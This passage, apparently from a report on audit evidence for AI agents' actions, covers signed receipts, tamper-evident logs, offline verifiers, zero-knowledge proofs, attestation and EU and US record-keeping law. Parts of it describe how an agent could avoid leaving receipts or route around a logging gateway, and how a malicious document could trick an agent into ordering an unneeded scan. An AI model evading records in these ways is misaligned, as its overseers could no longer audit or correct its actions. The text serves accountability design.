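Even with the token, she may not receive every matching receipt, because a log that holds twenty can return only ten, each with a valid proof. Figuera suggests having logs sign a statement that their answer is complete, downloading the whole log, or sending every receipt to several logs. The current version of Sello requires none of these.

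### Actions that leave no receipt

An agent can easily avoid all Sello receipts by using only services that do not issue them. The Philadelphia form accepted anonymous tips, so even if the police site had supported Sello, it would have received no token and could not have determined whose key to use.

Figuera proposes that certain services send the owner regular signals, called heartbeats, while the agent is working. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone is blocking messages. But an unbroken series from Shop A doesn't show whether the agent placed an order at Shop C, so heartbeats help detect blocked receipts but not unrecorded actions.

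A better defence is to make the logging process the agent's only route out of a closed network. *Hearsay* did this in each of its 84 runs, and no attempt to connect by another route succeeded. This worked because the experimenters controlled the whole environment. An outsider would need evidence that the operator had closed every other route.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) suggests one source of such evidence for gateways but leaves it to future work. The operator would run the gateway in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the program inside it. An outsider could compare this statement with a published version of the gateway. A match would show that nobody had tampered with the gateway, but an agent with a second network connection could still bypass it unless the statement also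 covered the network settings.

When no single record of an agent's actions is complete, an investigator can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) borrows a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose an investigator has the agent's activity logs and the final state of the systems it worked on, including files, database entries and sent mail. She finds 120 actions in both sources, 60 only in the logs and 20 only in the final state.

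The final state shows 140 actions, and the logs caught 120 of them, or six in seven. If the logs caught the same share of all other actions, the 60 that appear only in the logs are six-sevenths of 70. About 10 actions are therefore missing from both sources. In general, the estimate is the number found only in the first source times the number found only in the second, divided by the number found in both:

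60 × 20 / 120 = 10

Theodoro tested the method by shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded an agent system's logs. In 269 of 277 runs, the true number of actions lay within the estimate's 95% interval. The estimate was typically off by about four actions out of more than 300. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly because the laptop running them had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the result falls short of the standard set in advance.

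The second source has to be of a different kind from the first. When both sources were activity logs damaged by the same outage, the method succeeded in only 10 of the 277 runs. The method also depends on the logs losing hard-to-see actions no more often than other actions. In simulations where the logs lost hard-to-see actions just 20% more often, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, and the output included no warning.

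The method is therefore useful when entries were lost by accident, but it is nearly useless when the platform chose which ones to delete. It also estimates only how many actions went unrecorded, not which ones. Learning that about 10 of 210 actions went unrecorded would help a court decide how much weight to give a missing entry, but it would not reveal whether the disputed purchase was among them.

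### Collusion and incentives

A shop is independent of the agent's operator, but it benefits if the $140 sale stands, and it could sign a receipt for an order the agent never placed. Sello cannot detect this from one receipt. Figuera answers that a real purchase usually involves several parties, so a false receipt would lack matching ones from, say, the bank and the delivery company. This is a good reply for physical goods, but a weaker one for a digital service that both supplies the product and keeps the only record of its use.

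A dishonest service could also repeat a genuine receipt to make one order look like two. Sello tells owners to treat receipts as one event if they have the same key, token, action, hashes and time to the second. But the service writes the time, so it can change the time on the copy by a minute. The owner would then have to compare the receipts with her payments.

A bigger obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera acknowledges that adoption was zero in May 2026. A shop would have to manage another signing key and create evidence that customers could use against it. Figuera suggests that regulators might require receipts, payment systems might refuse to pay shops that don't issue them, or customers might pay more to shops that do.

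Payment systems seem the most promising of the three, because shops have to follow their rules and bear the cost of disputed charges. Google's payment protocol already has shops return a signed receipt when they check a mandate. A police tip line or a visa website has no comparable reason to adopt receipts, so they would probably remain least common for actions that involve no money.

### Who can read the records

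Encryption protects the owner's privacy but makes receipts harder for anyone else to use. If she loses her private key, every past receipt becomes unreadable. If she is accused of wrongdoing, she can refuse to decrypt the receipts or decrypt only the ones that help her. She could prove what a receipt contains by handing over her private key, but that would make all the others readable too.

Figuera proposes encrypting each receipt a second time for a regulator, who could then read it without the owner's help. Sello does not yet support this. It would help an investigation when both the platform and the owner refuse to cooperate. It would also give one authority a readable history of what many people's agents do, and anyone who stole the regulator's key would have the same access. Encrypting only receipts for high-risk actions, or splitting the key between two institutions, would reduce the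 danger.

Encrypting a receipt leaves its header readable, and the header shows which service issued the receipt and which token the agent used. If a clinic issues a receipt for the same token every Tuesday, an observer can learn something about the token's owner without decrypting the receipts. An agent could use a new token for each task to make its activity harder to link, but the owner would then have to keep every token to find her receipts.

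Gateways and model providers pose a larger privacy problem because they may store complete requests. A dispute over one shirt could expose months of a user's messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with laws that require companies to keep no more personal data than they need. They mention redaction, encryption and selective recording as possible solutions but do not show which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

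Hash chains and Merkle trees make deletion difficult because they depend on nobody removing an entry. Zhang proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when the data must be deleted. Nobody can then read the entries, but the tree remains valid because its hashes cover the encrypted versions. PunkGo does not yet do this. If it did, a company facing a lawsuit could destroy a key and claim it did so to comply with privacy rules, so someone outside the company would have to hold a copy of the key or approve its destruction.

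## Checking a preserved evidence file offline

A mandate, a log entry and a receipt can all be genuine and still be about different purchases. An outsider who wants to rely on them together has to check that they match, perhaps years later and without the platform's help. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program, the *verifier*, that makes these checks for messages between different organisations' agents.

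The example is an invented medical case with four messages. A family doctor's agent refers a patient to a consultant, whose agent orders an MRI scan. The laboratory's agent returns the result, and an agent then submits a claim to the insurer. If the insurer later disputes the claim, a reviewer needs to know who sent it, whether the sender had authority, and which scan result the claim relied on.

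### The bundle and the reviewer's own files

Each bundle covers one message. It always contains the message in its exact original form, the sender's signature, a signed checkpoint of the log and a Merkle proof that the log contains the message. It can also contain:

- a *witness signature*, with which a second party endorses the checkpoint
- a *continuity proof*, which shows that the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint
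- a *delegation chain*, the series of signed permissions that gave the sender its authority
- a receipt signed by the receiver

The reviewer also needs files she did not get from the party she is checking. These include hashes of the public keys she trusts, a list of what each key may sign, dated records of replaced and revoked keys, and the policy that applied at the time. For the insurance claim, she also needs the bundle for the scan result and a journal of the checkpoints the witness signed.

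The prototype looks up public keys in a registry stored inside the bundle, so a platform could forge a whole bundle, list its own key under the laboratory's name and pass every signature check. To guard against this, Alshammari and Bahsi tell the reviewer to compare the registry with an approved copy, using key hashes she obtained through a trusted channel. The prototype does not make this comparison itself.

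### The order of checks

The verifier works through the bundle in this order:

1. It confirms that the bundle has all its mandatory parts and that the message matches the hash in the log.
2. It checks the sender's signature on the message.
3. It checks the Merkle proof against the checkpoint, and the log's signature on the checkpoint.
4. It checks the witness's signature on the same checkpoint.
5. It confirms that the journal of witnessed checkpoints is intact and contains this one.
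6. It checks that the log has only grown since the earlier checkpoint.
7. It follows the delegation chain. Each permission must have a valid signature, name the right next holder, stay within the permission before it and apply to this message.
8. It checks the receiver's receipt.

The verifier stops at the first failure and reports which check failed. Steps 1 to 3 are always mandatory, and a *policy profile* determines which other steps are mandatory. An insurance claim also needs a valid scan result under every profile. If a bundle includes an optional witness signature or receipt, the verifier checks that too and rejects the bundle if the signature or receipt is invalid.

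The choice of profile can change the verdict. A bundle that passes a strict profile will also pass a looser one, but the reverse may not hold. In the prototype, every optional requirement is off by default, so a reviewer who changes nothing runs the weakest test. The verifier does not compare the profile with the policy the organisations originally agreed. An operator could run a loose profile and truthfully report that the verifier accepted the bundle, so a court should ask which profile produced the verdict.

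In the delegation check, the verifier decides whether a permission had expired by using the time the log's keeper wrote in the checkpoint. A dishonest keeper could backdate a checkpoint to make an expired permission look current. If the organisations obtained an outside timestamp for every checkpoint as soon as it was made, the verifier could spot a backdated one by the gap between the two times.

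### What acceptance means

Acceptance means that every check the profile requires has succeeded. For a bundle B and a profile P, Alshammari and Bahsi write CP(P) for the set of required checks and φ(B) = 1 when check φ succeeds:

Accept_P(B) ⇔ φ(B) = 1 for every φ in CP(P)

Each factual claim about the message has its own list of necessary checks. A bundle supports the claim only if the profile requires all of those checks and they all succeed. The claim that the insurer received the message needs steps 1 to 3 and a valid receipt. Without a receipt, acceptance does not show that the message was delivered, even if the log contains it.

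In ten tests of the prototype, the receiving system added an insurance claim to the log, then refused it because something was wrong with the earlier scan result. The log entry therefore did not prove that the insurer had taken on the claim.

A valid receipt shows only that the receiver signed a statement admitting the message for processing. It does not show that a person read the message, that the insurer paid, or that the agent decided correctly. If a malicious document tricked the consultant's agent into ordering an unnecessary scan, the order could still have a valid signature and a valid delegation chain.

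A rejection needs more interpretation, because the verifier has only two verdicts where Zhao has three. It rejects a bundle for a missing file as well as for a forged signature. In one test, it rejected an otherwise valid bundle because the researchers had moved the journal to another folder. A reviewer should treat that result as undecidable. Even a forged signature shows only that this bundle does not support the claim, since the sender may have had permission that a better bundle would prove.

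### How the verifier performed

Alshammari and Bahsi generated 300 synthetic medical cases with four messages each, which gave 1,200 valid bundles. They checked the 300 insurance claims three times under each of five profiles, and the verifier accepted them all.

They also made 17 invalid cases by changing or removing one thing in each. For example, they altered a message after it was signed, replaced a hash in a Merkle proof, moved a permission to a different message and deleted the scan result that a claim depended on. The verifier rejected all 17 under the strictest profile.

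A later test used only genuine evidence. The researchers kept each claim but replaced the result it relied on with another valid result for the same case and scan, such as a laboratory's later correction. An earlier version of the verifier accepted all 50 of these bundles, and another 50 in a follow-up, because it checked that the result was valid and concerned the right scan, but not that the claim relied on it. The researchers then had the sender sign a reference to the exact result, including its hash and log position. The corrected verifier rejected all 200 bundles with a wrong result.

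In 280 of 400 checks on corrupted input, the program crashed instead of rejecting the bundle. After the program was fixed, it rejected all 400.

With every optional check except the receipt turned on, verifying an insurance claim took a median of 930 milliseconds, including the time to start the program. Without the journal check, the median fell to 352 milliseconds. Dropping any other single check changed the median by less than half a percent.

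The journal check is slow because the verifier reads the whole journal, which had 1,200 records with two signatures each. For an insurance claim, it reads the journal twice, once for the claim and once for the scan result, for a total of 4,800 signature checks. In a separate test, extending the journal from 80 to 1,200 records raised the time from 299 to 853 milliseconds. At that rate, a journal of a million records would take about eight minutes, which is acceptable for one lawsuit but too slow for routine audits.

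Storage requirements are small by comparison. The median bundle was between 4.6 and 6.9 kilobytes, depending on message type, and the shared journal was 1.3 megabytes.

The tests show little about the value of the witness. The log and the witness had different keys, but the same administrators ran both, and a single process made both signatures. The prototype's witness also did not check that the log was consistent before signing. A dishonest operator could have shown two people different versions of the log, each with a valid witness signature. In real use, the witness would have to be a separate organisation that makes this check. Alshammari and Bahsi also exclude stolen keys and collusion among the parties that produce the evidence, though a court may have to consider both.

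### Keys and dates years later

Suppose the dispute over the insurance claim reaches a court in 2033. The laboratory has replaced its keys several times, and the company that ran the log has closed. The court needs to know which public keys were genuine in 2026 and whether each signer's key was valid when it was used.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, faces the same problem. It advises obtaining public keys separately from the server that issued the signing certificates, because an intruder who controls that server could supply false keys as well. It recommends keeping the keys in a file that lists the dates when each was valid.

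In the EU, a court can start from an official list of providers. Under the eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, a national supervisor can grant a provider *qualified* status after an independent assessment. Each member state publishes a signed, machine-readable list of its qualified providers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025) updated the format so that the lists can also cover ledgers and archives. The laboratory's own key would not be on the list, but a listed provider could have issued a *certificate*, a signed file linking the key to the laboratory.

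A certificate's expiry does not invalidate the signatures made before it. Under eIDAS, the certificate for a qualified signature must have been valid at the time of signing. Sigstore's certificates expire after only ten minutes. If a certificate was valid from 4:35 to 4:45 p.m. and a trusted timestamp shows that the signature existed at 4:41, a checker can still accept the signature years later.

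Stolen keys are harder to deal with. A qualified provider must publish a certificate's revocation within 24 hours of the request, and the revocation takes effect only on publication. Suppose a thief copies the laboratory's key on Monday morning, the laboratory reports the theft at noon, and the provider publishes the revocation on Tuesday morning. If the thief signs a false scan result on Monday afternoon, the certificate is still valid. Alshammari and Bahsi therefore want revocation records to include any known period of compromise as well as the official date, so a reviewer knows to look for other evidence of Monday's results.

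Qualified providers must keep the revocation status of certificates available after the certificates expire. After closing, the providers must also keep relevant records accessible for as long as legal proceedings may require. These duties help if the platform has disappeared, but they do not apply to a platform that issued its own keys without a qualified provider.

Verification software can also mishandle dates. According to Lutra Security's *sigstore-go fails to check signature timestamps against a signing key's validity period* (2026), one Sigstore library could accept a bundle signed with an expired key. The flaw affected only long-lived keys used without a certificate authority, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-54787*. OSV's *CVE-2026-48816* (2026) describes another library that relied on a log time that its proof did not protect, so an attacker could influence whether a certificate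 seemed valid. Developers have fixed both flaws, but anyone who saved only the word "verified" cannot repeat the check with the corrected software, which is a good reason to save the whole bundle.

Signatures that are secure today may also become forgeable later. Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype, for example, uses Ed25519 signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. The usual remedy is to add a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, to the whole bundle while the old signatures are still secure. The new timestamp shows that the signatures existed before anyone could forge them. The eIDAS Regulation provides for qualified preservation services that extend the period during which qualified signatures can be trusted.

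### What EU law presumes

Evidence from a qualified service has a legal advantage in the EU. A court presumes certain facts about it, so the other side has to show that they are wrong. The eIDAS Regulation sets out different presumptions for different services:

| Qualified service | What EU law presumes |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data has not changed |
| Electronic ledger | The records are in their true order and have not changed |
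| Registered delivery | The named sender sent the data, the named addressee received it, and the times are accurate |
| Electronic archive | The data has kept its integrity and comes from the stated source, for as long as the provider preserves it |

The presumption for ledgers covers the order of records, not the clock time of each, so a ledger entry may still need a timestamp. The presumption for registered delivery covers what a log entry leaves unproven, but both sides have to use the service. The UK kept the presumption for timestamps after leaving the EU, according to Better Regulation's *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*.

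These rules require one or more qualified providers to create and manage the ledger, so an ordinary blockchain does not qualify. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2531* (2025) also requires that users sign their records with keys that have qualified certificates, that hashes link the records, and that the provider keep its signing keys in certified hardware. Before the ledger rules existed, Sorge and Leicht (2022) argued that qualified timestamps offer more legal certainty than a blockchain alone and that the two can be combined. This is still good advice for anyone using a public blockchain.

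None of these presumptions makes the contents of a file true or complete.

### Proving compliance without revealing the details

A complete bundle may expose medical records or trade secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* can reduce this exposure by letting someone prove a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, applies this to a trading agent whose client has a limit of $10 million per order. The agent wants to place an order for $7.35 million, and a second agent must confirm that it is within the limit without learning the amount. The trading agent first creates a *commitment*, a value that hides the amount but prevents the agent from changing it later:

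C = vG + rH

Here v is the amount, r is a random number, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. The checker can subtract C from 10,000,000 × G to get a commitment to the difference between the limit and the order, again without learning v. The trading agent then proves that the amount and the difference are both whole numbers in a fixed range that starts at zero. For this order the difference is $2.65 million. For an order of $12.5 million it would be minus $2.5 million, and no valid proof would exist. (The software counts in cents, which does not affect the method.)

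Creating a proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0. The proof was 608 bytes long.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, attempt something more general, a proof that an agent's whole plan satisfies a policy. The checker sees the agent's public identifier, a hash of the plan, a single-use number and a time. The plan, the agent's secret key and the facts that entitle it to act stay private. The proof shows that three conditions hold:

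- The agent knows the secret behind its public identifier.
- The private plan has the hash that the checker sees.
- The private facts and the plan together satisfy the policy.

In 20 runs on a desktop computer, creating a proof took an average of 351.9 milliseconds and checking it took 309.4 milliseconds, including the time to start the software. The proof was 805 bytes long, and the policy and other conditions came to 531 arithmetic constraints. Each test used the same small policy, so the results do not show how long creating or checking a proof would take with a realistic policy.

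None of the three conditions requires anyone else to vouch for the private facts. As the paper describes the prototype, a dishonest operator could invent a fact, such as a higher spending limit, and still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls the same problem in the trading example a gap in *source integrity*. The proof shows that the hidden number is below the limit, but not that it matches the number in the order system.

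The prototype also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs. If the platform ran the setup alone, the proofs would be weak evidence in a dispute with the platform. Gopalakrishna's method needs no such setup, so it avoids this problem. An outsider with one proof from either system cannot confirm that nobody used that proof twice, and the same is true of Schrock's receipts.

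Hashing the plan for privacy can make a dispute harder to resolve. As with Sello's hashed receipts, someone has to reveal the plan before a court can tell whether it was to buy a toaster or a car. The prototype also adds no random number when it hashes the plan, so an observer who can guess the likely plans could hash each one and find the match.

A proof of authorization, like a signed approval, does not show what the agent then did. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest showing the agent's actions with receipts or with evidence from trusted hardware.

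The proofs also work only for rules that can be expressed as arithmetic, such as "no more than $10 million", and not for standards such as "clearly superior". Proving that a language model produced a particular output from a particular input is possible in principle, but Gopalakrishna cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Even then, the proof would not show that the output was a good decision.

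### Attesting which software ran

*Hardware attestation* gives an outside checker evidence of which program handled the data. In a trusted execution environment, the processor computes a *measurement*, which is a hash of the program in its protected area. It then signs the measurement with a key that the checker can trace to the hardware's maker or the cloud provider.

Comparing the measurement with that of a published version would make it much harder for an operator to run a harness that writes false logs. But attestation identifies a program and doesn't show that it works properly. SWE-agent left replies out of its logs even though no one had tampered with it, so a valid attestation could have accompanied its incomplete records.

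Gopalakrishna links attestation to zero-knowledge proofs to address the gap in source integrity. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the single-use number and the order's reference, and the proof depends on a hash of the attestation. This prevents anyone from attaching a genuine attestation from one order to the proof for another.

Gopalakrishna tested this design with a simulated attestation authority whose secret key anyone could derive. The tests show that the software handles valid and invalid attestations correctly, but they provide no evidence of security against a dishonest operator. Gopalakrishna has not yet run the design on real hardware.

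The program's input is another weak point. On Amazon's cloud, for example, a protected program has no network connection of its own and receives all data through the surrounding computer, which the operator may control. An operator could therefore feed the genuine program a false order amount. An encrypted connection from the order system directly into the protected area prevents this, provided the measured program has a built-in way to recognise the order system. The operator could still block the data but could not change it.

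Every new build of the program has a new measurement. A reviewer in 2033 would need the approved measurement from the day of the action and a copy of that exact build, since a current build would not match.

### What to save on the day

Some of this evidence is impossible to recreate later. On the day of the action, someone outside the platform's control should save:

- the exact message or order, its signature and the response
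- the grant or mandate, every permission in the delegation chain, the policy version and a signed statement that the permissions were still in force
- the log entry with its Merkle proof, the signed checkpoint, an earlier checkpoint with the continuity proof, and any witness signatures
- the receipt from the receiving service, and separate proof of delivery if the receipt does not cover it
- the public keys and certificates, their revocation status and a note of where each came from
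- for an attestation, the signed statement, the approved measurement and the exact version of the program
- for a zero-knowledge proof, the proof, the rule it covers, the key for checking it and, in the owner's hands, the private values
- a trusted timestamp, preferably a qualified one, on a hash of all these files

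## Legal duties to keep records

A grant or log entry can be saved only if a company created it. In a few fields, the law requires companies to keep such records. The EU's AI Act has a general duty to log what certain AI systems do, but that duty has not taken effect and will not cover most agents that shop, send email or fill in forms. Rules for stockbrokers and car makers are narrower, but they also ensure that someone outside the company can read the records.

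### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes logging duties only for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It divides these duties between the provider and the deployer. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If an employer buys a hiring agent from a software company, the seller is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A shopper who uses an assistant to buy herself a toaster is neither. The duties also apply to companies outside the EU if the system's output is intended for use there.

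Four provisions deal with records. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them as they now stand:

| Provision | Who must comply | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| Article 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation, quality-management records, assessors' decisions and declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
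| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose calls for, and at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | The same |

Article 12 requires logs to record events relevant to three purposes: spotting when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring how it runs while a deployer uses it. The article specifies which events to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

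Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists three purposes for logging, and settling a dispute over a single action is not one of them. The provider of a hiring agent could log only each candidate's score and the time, and argue that this is enough. A regulator could reply that an employer cannot monitor the agent without knowing which rejections a recruiter approved, especially since the Act also requires human oversight. The regulator's reading seems better, but the wording of Article 12 does not require it.

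The documents covered by Article 18 describe how a system works in general, much like the configuration in Zhao's State A. They may show that a hiring agent was able to reject applicants without approval, but not whether it did. Member states must set conditions for keeping these documents available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. The articles on logs contain no similar rule, although an investigator of one disputed action would need the logs far more.

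The duties cover only logs "under their control", so the software company will usually have to keep the logs if the hiring agent runs on its servers, and the employer will if the agent runs on the employer's servers. If a third company supplies the underlying model, neither article requires it to keep its copies of the model calls, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring agent. In the *Hearsay* experiments, those were the copies an operator could not rewrite.

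### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems. It came into force six days before they were due to start on August 2, 2026. All four provisions will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

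Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the logging duties for years. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model, as agent makers often do, would count as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design does not change.

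### Agents outside the high-risk class

The Act lists eight areas in which particular uses of AI are high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI systems are also high-risk if they are products, or safety components of products, for which EU law requires an outside safety assessment, such as certain lifts, toys and medical devices.

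An assistant that buys toasters falls into neither group, and neither do agents that send email, book hotels or edit a company's code, unless they do so for one of the listed uses. An agent's class depends on the purpose its provider intends, not on how much damage it could do, so access to a family's bank account does not by itself make an agent high-risk. The categories are also narrow. For example, software that helps an immigration authority examine visa applications is high-risk, but an agent that fills in the forms for applicants is not.

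Even within the eight areas, a system falls outside the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" (an agent that sorts application letters by date might qualify) or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasons and register the system. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, such as an agent that builds a picture of each applicant's personality.

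A general-purpose agent can also become high-risk when someone else changes its intended purpose. If an employer changes an office assistant's intended purpose to screening applicants, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. But the employer may have no way to add logging to software it did not write. The original provider has to cooperate, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

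The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that show which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. The codes add no logging duty for agents.

### What the duties leave out

Even an agent inside the high-risk class could comply with all four provisions and still leave an outsider unable to tell whether it had permission to act:

| Evidence needed to test authority | What the four provisions require |
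|---|---|
| Grant | No explicit duty to record who permitted what |
| Exact action | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with no general list of details |
| Independent writer | None; the system generates the logs, and the provider or deployer keeps them |
| Tamper evidence | No signatures, hash chains or similar measures |
| Outside checkpoint | None |
| Retention | At least six months for logs, subject to other law; 10 years for documents |

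Another article requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they work. This may protect a log from intruders, but it does not stop a provider from editing its own log, which is the danger when the provider is a party to the dispute.

The missing details could come from technical standards. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* (a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Two standards deal with logging, and both were still drafts at the end of 2025. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and an information model for recording events in AI systems. The European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus cited delays in preparing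 standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The standard's drafters could help outsiders a lot with little effort by including a field for the grant of authority each action relied on. Adding this field will be far harder once thousands of products have settled on a format. But a standard for the log's format cannot ensure that an independent party writes the log, because Article 12 does not require it.

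### Six months of logs and three years to sue

Suppose a hiring agent goes on sale in January 2028, after the duties begin. On March 1 it rejects an applicant, although the employer's policy requires a recruiter to approve every rejection. The employer keeps the logs for six months and deletes them on September 1. On November 1, a former employee tells the applicant that no recruiter saw her application. Suppose also that she has three years from that day to sue.

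Her claim stays open until November 1, 2031, 44 months after the rejection. The logs existed for only the first six of those months and were gone two months before she had any reason to ask for them. They are missing for the remaining 38 months, including the whole time she knows enough to sue, so a court would have to decide a claim brought then without them. If the three years ran from the rejection, the claim would expire on March 1, 2031, and the logs would still be missing for 30 of the 36 months.

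The provider's technical documentation would survive until 2038. It might prove that the agent could reject applicants by itself, but no one could determine whether it rejected this one without approval unless another record, such as an email or the recruiter's calendar, happened to show this.

The applicant could argue that the employer should have kept the log for longer than six months. The Act sets six months as the minimum, but it also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. If rejected applicants commonly sue after a year, keeping a hiring log for only six months is hard to defend. But with this argument the applicant could at best prove that the employer broke a rule, and could not recover the log.

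Three years is a realistic retention period. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which covers software in products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, gives injured people three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. In England, a person usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. Lawmakers can also set a retention period for a particular kind of dispute. California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for at least four years.

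### Two rules that let outsiders read the records

US securities law has long addressed the risk that a company's records may be unavailable when someone needs them. Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, stockbrokers must keep some records, such as ledgers, for six years. They must keep others, including order records and business communications, for three years, and keep the most recent two years' worth easy to reach.

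A broker that stores these records electronically must either use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion so that an examiner can recreate the original record. Both methods protect the integrity of stored records, but the broker still writes the entries.

The rule also requires the broker to file in advance, with the body that examines it, a signed *undertaking*, a formal promise to furnish the records promptly on reasonable request. The signer can be a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party, but must have access to the records. Any other company that prepares or stores records for the broker must file its own undertaking with the SEC. If the broker can reach its records without its cloud host's help, the host may file a narrower undertaking, promising to facilitate and not impede access by the SEC or by a trustee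 winding up a failed broker.

The undertakings work well when a platform has disappeared, because someone other than the failed company has already accepted a duty to provide the files. But they benefit regulators and trustees, so a customer who disputes a trade has to get the records from the broker, a regulator or a court.

By contrast, the American rule on crash recorders in cars, 49 CFR Part 563, applies only to recorders that manufacturers choose to install. In light vehicles, these recorders must capture certain data in a standard form, including the car's speed, whether the driver was braking and whether she wore a seat belt. The rule originally required two speed readings a second for the last five seconds before a crash. A 2024 amendment raises this to ten readings a second for the last 20 seconds in future vehicles.

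Several details of Part 563 would be useful for agents:

- The data must include a field that indicates whether the recorder saved the complete file.
- After a crash that deploys an airbag, the recorder must lock the data so that later events cannot overwrite it.
- In the crash tests the rule refers to, the data must remain readable for at least ten days.
- The manufacturer must ensure, through a licence or otherwise, that a tool for reading the data is commercially available within 90 days of the first sale of the vehicle.

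The last requirement lets an accident investigator with lawful access to the car read the recorder without asking the manufacturer. A 2015 federal law protects the owner's privacy by treating the data as hers. Others generally need her consent or a court's permission to read it, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations.

The comparison with agents has limits. An investigator can plug a reading tool into a damaged car, but an agent's log is usually on a company's server, and a reading tool is useless without the file. The manufacturer also designs the recorder, so the record is not independent evidence in a case against the manufacturer. Finally, the required data do not include what a driver-assistance system detected or decided, so a dispute about such a system, like the Tesla litigation, may still depend on other files the company holds.

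A rule for agents could combine the two approaches. It would require the platform to deposit its logs with an unaffiliated company that had promised to furnish them, and to use a published format that anyone could check with freely available software. Neither measure requires new cryptography. Depositing the logs would not guarantee their accuracy, but if the platform did so daily, any entry it falsified after a complaint would conflict with the copy already deposited.

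### Financial rules applied to agents

Under the AI Act, banks, insurers and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs of a high-risk system as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. A bank may therefore keep the logs of its credit-scoring agent for much longer than six months.

EU trading rules already come close to what an outsider needs. Investment firms must keep order and transaction data for five years. They must also report executed transactions in many financial instruments to a regulator by the end of the next working day, and the report must identify the algorithm if software made the investment decision. If a trading agent buys $7.35 million of shares on Monday, a regulator should have a record of the trade and a code identifying the software by Tuesday night. The firm writes the report, but it can't quietly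 change the regulator's copy after a client complains. The report doesn't include the client's $10 million limit, so it is evidence of what the agent did but not of what the client permitted.

American brokers must make a record of each customer order, even if they never execute it. The SEC's Rule 17a-3 requires that record to include the order's terms, the account, the time the broker received the order and who entered it. If the customer entered it through an electronic system, a note saying so is enough. If the customer's AI assistant logs in with her password and places an order, the broker will record that she placed it herself. Amazon's web logs would similarly attribute Comet's actions to the customer.

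FINRA, which supervises US brokers day to day, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. The report lists risks of AI agents, including that they may go beyond what the user intended and that their chains of steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It creates no new legal duties, but suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

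A broker's existing duty to keep business communications clearly covers an email that its agent sends to a client. It is less clear whether the duty also covers the instructions an employee types to the agent, or the messages that two of the broker's agents exchange. These records are often the only evidence of what the employee authorised, so a broker that wants to be able to defend its trades would be wise to keep them either way.

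### The AI AGENT Act

A bill before the US Senate would require record-keeping for the kind of agent the AI Act leaves out. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or AI AGENT Act, as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026. It would give users of large online platforms the right to have an agent act for them on the same terms that apply when they act themselves. Companies offering such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

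According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would have to follow their users' instructions and expectations and keep "real-time auditable records". Users could not waive these duties. The earlier discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is more specific. Under the June text:

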